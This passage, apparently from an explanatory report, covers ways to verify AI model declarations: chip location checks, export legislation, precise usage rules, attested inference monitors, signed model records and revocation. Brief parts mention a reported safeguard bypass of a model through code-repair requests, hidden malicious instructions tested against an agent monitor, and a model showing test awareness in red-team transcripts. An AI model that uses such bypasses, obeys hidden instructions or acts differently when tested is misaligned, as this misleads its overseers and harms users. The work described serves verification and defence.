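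An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive faster than light allows. So a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow or missing one leaves its location unknown. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using response times for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

Ansari cites an estimate that the system, with a few dozen landmark servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that setup would take two to four years, but Avellar and Grunewald now think about one year is enough.

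None of this locates the people using the model. If somebody in Shanghai sends a question to Model M, the chip in Virginia still responds to a nearby landmark within a millisecond. Timing the user's computer would help only a little, because a person in Shanghai can operate a laptop in Virginia remotely. Response times can't locate stored weights either, since a copy on a disk doesn't respond to challenges.

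The method therefore supports only the claim about where inference runs, and the verifier also needs evidence that Model M is running on that chip. Today's cloud services provide neither kind of evidence. They let customers choose a region, but Ansari found that their records show where the provider received and routed a request, not which physical chip processed it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a weaker version 42 to 0 in March 2026. That version didn't require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it let companies count their existing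 security practices toward compliance, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. It would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, approved the measure on 3 December 2026. It is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

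The measure might not lead to response-time checks, because it allows inventory monitoring instead. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its software, which can track chips' locations for American government audits.

### Rewriting a vague usage policy

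Suppose Model M's usage policy says, "Customers must not use the model for malicious cyber activity." A bank's security team writes attack code to test its own network, and can't tell from this sentence whether it is breaking the rule. An auditor couldn't tell either. A checkable rule would specify who it applies to, what they are trying to achieve, what they do, in what circumstances, and which cases it exempts:

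| Part | Model M's rule U-1 |
|---|---|
| Actor | Any customer, and any software acting for one |
| Purpose | To enter or disrupt a computer system |
| Action | Writing or running code that exploits a software flaw |
| Condition | The system belongs to somebody other than the customer |
| Exception | The owner has agreed in writing, and the customer has filed the agreement with the developer |

The bank's team can now test its own network, and an outside contractor can test it after filing the bank's permission. A criminal group attacking the same network would break the rule.

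Purpose is the hardest part to check. According to Anthropic's statement, the bypass that led to the June order consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders make the same request every day, so neither the request nor the model's answer necessarily shows what the user plans to do with the result.

A precise rule also leaves gaps. U-1 wouldn't forbid a criminal from asking Model M for an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, because the email doesn't exploit a software flaw. The developer could add a second rule for deception. It could also keep the vague sentence in its contract to cover cases nobody foresaw, and declare only the precise rules in the record.

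### Contracts, account checks and safeguards

A contract lets the developer close an account or sue, but only after it discovers a breach. Anthropic's experience with foreign subsidiaries shows how easily a customer can get around written terms when nobody checks who owns it.

**Account checks** catch some of these customers. Avellar and Grunewald say a seller can search company filings for hidden links to restricted organisations. They rate this as moderately effective before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. If the Chinese company bought its stake in the Virginia firm after the firm opened its account, the original check would not have found the link.

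Ansari examined four large providers and found that all identify the accounts making requests, though this is less than a full check of the customer's identity. In June, Anthropic could presumably tell which accounts were using Fable 5, but not the nationality of the people using them.

**Safeguards in or around the model** can act on each request. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though that figure, as with any safeguard, depends on what the testers tried. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. It deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that a minor bypass is less likely to reach anything dangerous.

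A classifier can detect attack code, which makes it useful for the "action" part of U-1. It can't determine whether the customer owns the target, so the developer also has to use account checks and filed documents.

### Attested inference

None of these methods proves to an outsider that the developer applied its rules. Attested inference would do so by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a statement that includes the rules in force.

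Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a prototype for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as email. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model turns the user's request into a list of expected actions, together with the applicable laws and any conditions for stopping.
2. The TEE signs this list.
3. Before the agent acts, a monitor compares the action with the list and blocks anything that doesn't match.
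4. The monitor records every action and decision in a chain of hashes, and one signature covers the whole chain.

To apply a privacy law, the monitor describes each action by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and terms of transfer. For example, a hospital's agent might send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient were a marketing company instead, the law could require a different decision even though the other four parts were the same.

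Duddu and colleagues tested three small open models on 400 scenarios, using simulated tools. Rules that required only an exact comparison blocked every unauthorised tool call and allowed every legitimate one. A tool can also make requests to the operating system that the monitor doesn't see. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74 per cent of unauthorised requests, while the monitor and the operating system's own restrictions together stopped all of them.

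Enforcement of privacy law was less reliable because another language model had to interpret the law. For one of the three agents, it blocked only 82 per cent of illegal disclosures. For the other two, it blocked all illegal disclosures but also between 4 and 10 per cent of legal ones. A developer that wants to use attested inference therefore has good reason to write rules that a program can apply without interpretation. In U-1, a program could confirm that the customer has filed a permission document, but judging the customer's purpose would need something like the language model in this experiment.

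The monitoring added less than 1 per cent to the running time, beyond the overhead of using a TEE. The test covered attackers who hid malicious instructions in material the agent read. But the list of permitted actions comes from the user's own request, so a user who asks for something harmful gets a plan for doing it, and only the legal check can block it. Duddu and colleagues also excluded physical attacks on the hardware.

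Ansari found that none of the four main AI companies offers attested inference through its ordinary online service, even though suitable hardware exists. If it were required, Ansari thinks they could comply within two or three years. Ansari also reviewed 20 mechanisms and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### After the weights become public

If Model M's developer published the weights, anybody with enough hardware could run a copy. Most of the limits would then fail:

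| Limit | While the developer runs Model M | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | The developer controls the copies | Copies can be anywhere |
| Location of inference | The developer's chips can answer landmarks | Checks work only on chips that somebody monitors |
| Location and ownership of users | The developer can check accounts | People running their own copies need no account |
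| Use limits in a contract | The developer can close the account | A licence may still bind users, but breaches are hard to discover |
| Refusals trained into the model | They work unless a user gets past them | Fine-tuning can remove them |
| Filters outside the model | They screen every request | Anyone running a copy can leave them out |
| Attested inference | It can show which rules applied | It works only if the operator uses it |

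Publication can't be reversed, because the developer can't recall copies that other people hold. Some controls can still survive on commercial platforms because, as Ansari points out, fine-tuning removes safeguards inside a model but not those that a platform applies from outside. A cloud company that offers Model M could therefore keep its own filters and account checks, although a determined user could avoid them by renting bare chips and installing a copy.

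Export controls might stop applying too. The Harvard Law Review notes that American regulations exempt software already widely available, and suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption even for Fable 5, whose weights are private. The argument would presumably be much stronger for a model that anyone could download.

A licence would be the main remaining limit. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI allow an open-source licence to include safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The terms must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A licence that allows only research or non-commercial use doesn't count as open source under the guidelines, so the developer would lose the exemption from some documentation duties. Model M's developer could probably put U-1 in an open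 licence, but not a clause banning competitors from using the model. Neither clause would let the developer find out what people were doing with their copies.

### Who sets the limits

The EU guidelines affect which limits an open-source developer can impose. California and Illinois let the developer choose its own limits and require only that it publish any generally applicable restrictions. A developer with no restrictions could comply by reporting that it has none. Illinois's compliance audits may not check whether customers obey the usage policy.

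A developer can go much further voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The programme, called Project Glasswing, limits both who may use the model and for what. The list of organisations is easier to verify than the purpose. The list also needn't follow national borders, and Anthropic later announced an extension to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

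A government can reject a supplier's limits when it is the customer. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

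The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

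### Should a supplier be able to bind a government?

Voters can replace a government and courts can stop an illegal surveillance programme, but neither has the same power over a company's usage policy. On this view, a private supplier should not decide how an elected government defends the country. The military also needs tools that will work in an emergency. If a supplier could change or withdraw its model because it disapproved of an operation, commanders would have to plan around the company's opinions. If several suppliers each set their own policy, an action allowed in one system might be forbidden in another.

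The reply is that a contract binds a government only if the government signs it. A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from another company, build its own model or pass a law. Suppliers may also know more about their products' weaknesses than buyers do. A company that doubts its model can reliably tell soldiers from civilians has good reason not to sell it for choosing targets.

The objection is stronger against a supplier's control after a sale than against terms agreed before it. A government could remove most of that control by running a fixed version of the model on its own computers and checking its hash, so the supplier couldn't alter it. Attested inference could then record which rules were in force, for a court or an inspector to examine later. The supplier would probably never see those records and would have to trust the government's oversight.

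Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be more durable in legislation, which could cover every supplier and agency. Anthropic made a similar argument about its own releases in June, when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Until legislatures act, a record should at least show whether a model's limits apply to government customers. Otherwise, readers may assume protections that a confidential contract has removed.

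Model M's developer can now fill in the last row. The entry is invented, and it lists the four geographic claims separately:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment constraints | Weights: unpublished, in the developer's data centres in Ireland and Virginia. Inference: same sites; yearly inspections, no response-time checks. Users: billing addresses in the EU or the United States. Ownership: no customer more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered outside a published list of countries. Use: rule U-1, through contract, account checks and filters; no attested inference. Government customers: same limits, with any exceptions listed. Lapses if the weights become public. |

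## How one record ties the four declarations to one model

Suppose Model M's developer calculates training compute for the original weights and has testers attack a version fine-tuned to refuse more requests. It then sells a compressed version with different filters. Every row of the model's record could be true, yet the rows would describe three versions, and customers would be using one that nobody had tested. To prevent this, each row has to identify the version it describes in a way outsiders can check.

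### Hashing the whole package

A hash of the weights, the obvious identifier, wouldn't reflect every change that affects how a model behaves. The developer could change the configuration file or the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) without changing the hash.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that solves this problem. The developer lists every file in the package with its hash and then signs the list, so verification fails if anybody swaps the tokenizer.

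Model M's list could also include its filter software, and each row could then refer to the files it depends on. If a filter changed, the compute figure would still apply because it depends only on the weights, but the safeguard test would no longer apply because it depends on the whole package.

### A chain of signed statements

Each step in making a model turns some files into others. If a signed statement gives the hashes of both, the output of one step should match the input of the next:

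1. **Data:** raw text and a cleaning program produce the training dataset.
2. **Training:** the dataset, architecture and settings produce the weights.
3. **Evaluation:** the weights and a set of questions produce a score.
4. **Release:** the weights, tokenizer and filters make up the package.

If the developer tested one set of weights and released another, the hashes in steps 3 and 4 would differ.

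*PAL*M* puts much of this chain inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and defines three operations on models before release:

| Operation | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Architecture, training dataset, settings, tokenizer | Trained model |
| Optimisation, such as fine-tuning or compression | Model, tokenizer, settings, type of optimisation, and sometimes a dataset or adapter | Modified model |
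| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test dataset | Score |

The TEE carries out the operation, hashes the inputs and output, and signs the hashes together with evidence about the graphics chip. A verifier can check the hashes without seeing the data, for example by comparing the test dataset's hash with one the auditor supplied.

None of the definitions includes a FLOP total, but a verifier with confidential access to the architecture and settings could confirm that they match the signed hashes and then calculate the total.

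Large datasets don't fit in the TEE's protected memory, so a dishonest operator could let the TEE hash a dataset on disk and then replace some of it before training. *PAL*M* therefore hashes each record as training reads it, along with its position in the dataset. It combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the reading order, since training usually reads records at random.

Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record. If Model M's 15 trillion tokens were split into records of 1,024 tokens, as in the training experiment, hashing them would take about 410 days on one processor core, or about ten hours on 1,000 cores.

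*PAL*M* gives its overhead as a share of the total running time, which makes it look slightly smaller than the usual comparison with the same work done without the system. The published times, for datasets kept on disk, work out as follows:

| Work | Without *PAL*M* | With *PAL*M* | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
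| Compressing Llama 3.1 8B (no dataset) | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |

Both columns include the overhead of running in a TEE. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, attestation added about three seconds to GPT-2's training. Attesting single answers from Llama roughly tripled the running time, mostly because the TEE had to hash the whole model. Over a 50-question session, the extra time fell to 13 per cent.

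These results are encouraging for fine-tuning and testing, but they don't establish that the method would work for Model M's original training. Model M has about 1,600 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The prototype used one graphics chip and assumed the weights fit in its memory. Model M's weights take up 400 gigabytes, and its training used 10,000 chips. *PAL*M* leaves training across many machines to future work and doesn't cover physical attacks.

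### Property cards and supply-chain records

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system that assembles signed statements into one document. Developers often publish a "model card", a short description of a model's uses, training and test results, which readers have to trust. Laminator builds the card from fragments that TEEs have signed. Each fragment identifies the model by the hash of the model's file, and the verifier collects all the fragments with the same hash. The verifier also has a list of the claims each program may be used to support, so a program approved to measure accuracy can't be used to certify the training data.

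A Laminator card can also include certificates from outsiders. These would be useful for Model M because no TEE can establish how skilled the model's testers were or who owns its customers.

The experiments were much smaller than *PAL*M*'s. They used ordinary processors, and the largest model had 14.7 million parameters. Attestation added at most 0.32 per cent to training time. Duddu and colleagues point out that a TEE can attest that training used a particular privacy technique, but not that the programmers implemented it correctly.

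Software companies already trace how they build ordinary programs, and several of their tools now cover AI:

- **in-toto** is a format for signed statements about each step. A verifier can check that the expected people carried out the steps in the right order.
- **Sigstore** issues signing credentials and records signatures in a public log.
- **An AI bill of materials** is an inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system.

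In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* set out the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* lists seven categories, one of which covers each model's name, version, training properties and hashes. A regulator could use the hashes to match a company's inventory to Model M's record.

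*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes combining these tools. Developers would write claims about training as in-toto statements, sign them through Sigstore and attach them to the model's hash. A company would check the claims before using the model, then allow, quarantine or block it. The proposed claims cover the data, code, settings and type of chip, but not total FLOP, so a compute regime would have to add it.

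All these records depend on an honest signer. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform signs the record, called a bill of materials, rather than the developer. The developer uploads a model, data and settings but can't run its own code, which makes the record much harder to tamper with. Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds per training job. However, the prototype supports only a few approved kinds of training, and a frontier developer would want to write its own code.

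*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating any of these records as proof that a system is safe. A model with a hidden harmful behaviour can still have an honest record, with a valid signature, a complete inventory and an unbroken chain of hashes.

### What a start-up measurement leaves out

The measurement that a TEE signs at start-up could show that Model M's approved training program was ready to run, but the operator could still give the program a different dataset later or stop it early.

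*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. In its system, the hardware signs a record after every step, containing hashes of the input, the code and the output. An auditor joins the records into a graph. If a participant skipped the step that removes personal information, that step is missing from the graph, and if somebody changed the data between steps, the hashes don't match.

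The system slowed training by less than 12 per cent. The full design needs changes to the chip's firmware, so Guo and colleagues tested a version with slightly weaker security.

A record of this kind proves that a step happened at least once. It can't rule out undeclared training elsewhere.

### Model M's completed record

Model M's developer can now put the model's four entries into one record, which identifies the model as version 1.0 and includes the signed list of file hashes. The signers and evidence are invented, like the rest of the example.

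| | Training compute | Architecture class | Red-team results | Deployment constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Entry** | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, cumulative, under the EU's July 2025 annex | Dense transformer; 200 billion parameters, all active; text in, text out; general-purpose; readable reasoning; no parent models | CY-1, safeguards on: no successes in 300 attempts. Capability test not yet run | Weights and inference in Ireland and Virginia; customers billed in the EU or US; ownership limit; rule U-1; same limits for governments, with any exceptions listed |
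| **Depends on** | Weights | Weights and configuration | Whole package | Whole package |
| **Signer** | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer and independent evaluator | Developer, and an inspector for the two sites |
| **Evidence** | Parameter and token counts, training logs | Configuration file and weights | Sealed transcripts | Inspection report, contracts, account records |
| **Strength** | Company's statement | Checked by an auditor | Checked by an outside evaluator | Sites inspected; otherwise a company's statement |
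| **Uncertainty** | Within 30 per cent | Parameter count exact; "general-purpose" is a judgement | Up to 26 per cent of attack ideas might work; signs of test awareness in 156 transcripts | Who is using a customer's account |
| **Expiry** | None for these weights, unless somebody finds an error | None for these weights, unless somebody finds an error | Six months, or sooner after a relevant change or new attack | One year after the last inspection, or when the weights become public |

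No row has a hardware signature. The compute figure, which determines whether the EU presumes systemic risk, has the weakest support. A single label for the whole record, such as "verified", would hide these differences.

### Checking the rows against each other

With all the entries in one place, a verifier can make several cheap checks:

- **Compute against size and data.** Recalculating from the parameters, training tokens and synthetic data gives 1.92 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the entry.
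- **Size against the file.** At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, the weights should take up about 400 gigabytes. A 200-gigabyte file would mean that the parameter count is wrong or the developer has compressed the model.
- **Compute against chip time.** Pre-training on 10,000 H100 chips for 53 days implies 40 per cent utilisation. If the logs showed only 30 days, utilisation would have to be 71 per cent, above the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent.
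- **Tests against inputs.** The testers used only text. If customers could also upload images, either the architecture entry would be wrong or the tests would have missed a route of attack.
- **Dates and hashes.** The tests should come after training, and the package the testers attacked should have the same hash as the one on sale.

These checks are good at finding mistakes, but a developer who lied carefully could pass them. Suppose it declared half its true total token count and half its synthetic data. The declared compute would fall to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The file size would still be right, and 53 days of pre-training would imply 20 per cent utilisation, which is low but believable. To detect this, the verifier would need chip counters, a signed hash of the real dataset or some other evidence from the training run.

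### Fine-tuning and compressing Model M

Suppose the developer fine-tunes Model M on 200 billion more tokens, creating version 1.1. The developer then compresses version 1.1 from 16 bits per parameter to 4, creating version 1.1-small. The weights shrink from 400 gigabytes to 100 and fit on two H100 chips instead of five.

Fine-tuning adds 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (200 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and compression adds very little. The total rises from 1.92 × 10²⁵ to about 1.94 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still rounds to 1.9 × 10²⁵.

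| Field | Version 1.1 (fine-tuned) | Version 1.1-small (compressed) |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | New | New |
| Training compute | Add the fine-tuning and sign again | Carry over the total from version 1.1 |
| Architecture class | Keep the description, and list version 1.0 as the parent | Keep the description, and add the 4-bit format and version 1.1 as the parent |
| Red-team results | Redo | Redo the safeguard test |
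| Deployment constraints | Confirm that the same limits apply | Confirm them, and review security because a stolen copy is easier to run |

Two *PAL*M* optimisation statements, one for fine-tuning and one for compression, could connect the versions. They would prove where version 1.1-small came from, but not that it behaves like version 1.0.

The developer might not need to repeat the capability test for the compressed version. Compression usually makes a model slightly less capable, so version 1.1's result is probably a cautious estimate. The safeguards would still need testing, because compression could also weaken the model's tendency to refuse. If the developer sells both versions, each needs its own record.

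### Revoking a record

The developer can't withdraw a signature by deleting its own copy, because other people's copies will still pass verification. Relying parties therefore need somewhere to check whether a record is current. A public log would work if signers could add entries but nobody could remove them. Each row would need its own status, because different events affect different rows:

- **The developer releases version 1.1.** The old record is still true, and customers who use version 1.0 still need it. The log should add a link to the new record.
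- **Somebody publishes a new attack.** Only the red-team row lapses.
- **An auditor finds an error in the token count.** The developer revokes the compute row and signs a corrected one. The records of every version made from those weights need the same correction.
- **A thief steals the developer's signing key.** Anything signed after the theft is suspect. The thief could put an earlier date on a false statement, so the log has to add its own time to each entry.

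Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend storing signing keys in dedicated hardware and changing them regularly, which would limit the damage if a key were stolen. Because a developer has a commercial reason to delay bad news, evaluators should be able to revoke their own signatures, and a regulator should be able to mark any row as disputed.

### What stays confidential

The developer can keep the weights, training data, detailed settings and attack transcripts private and publish only their hashes. To keep outsiders from guessing which dataset a hash represents, Guo and colleagues combine it with a random number. The developer can give that number to an auditor who needs to check the dataset.

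Different readers also need different parts of the evidence. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) makes this a design requirement for its system of signed records, which lets participants control who can see each dataset and model component. For Model M, the AI Office might see the token count, an evaluator the transcripts, and the public only the four entries.

### One record or four filings?

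Separate filings fit existing law better than a combined file, because the EU collects compute figures privately while California requires developers to publish use limits. The declarations also expire at different times, and a leak of one filing would expose less than a leak of all four.

But separate filings make it more likely that the four declarations will describe different versions of a model. An office that receives only the compute figure can't tell whether the red-team report covers the same version, and nobody may be responsible for comparing the two.

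The best arrangement is probably four separately signed statements with a short public index. The index would give the model's version, the hashes of its files and the status of each statement. Each office could keep its filing confidential, and any of them could check that the others referred to the same files. Laminator already joins signed fragments by hash in much this way. Governments sharing such a system would have to agree on which files to include and how to hash them. Otherwise, two regulators could calculate different hashes for the same model and have no way to match their records.
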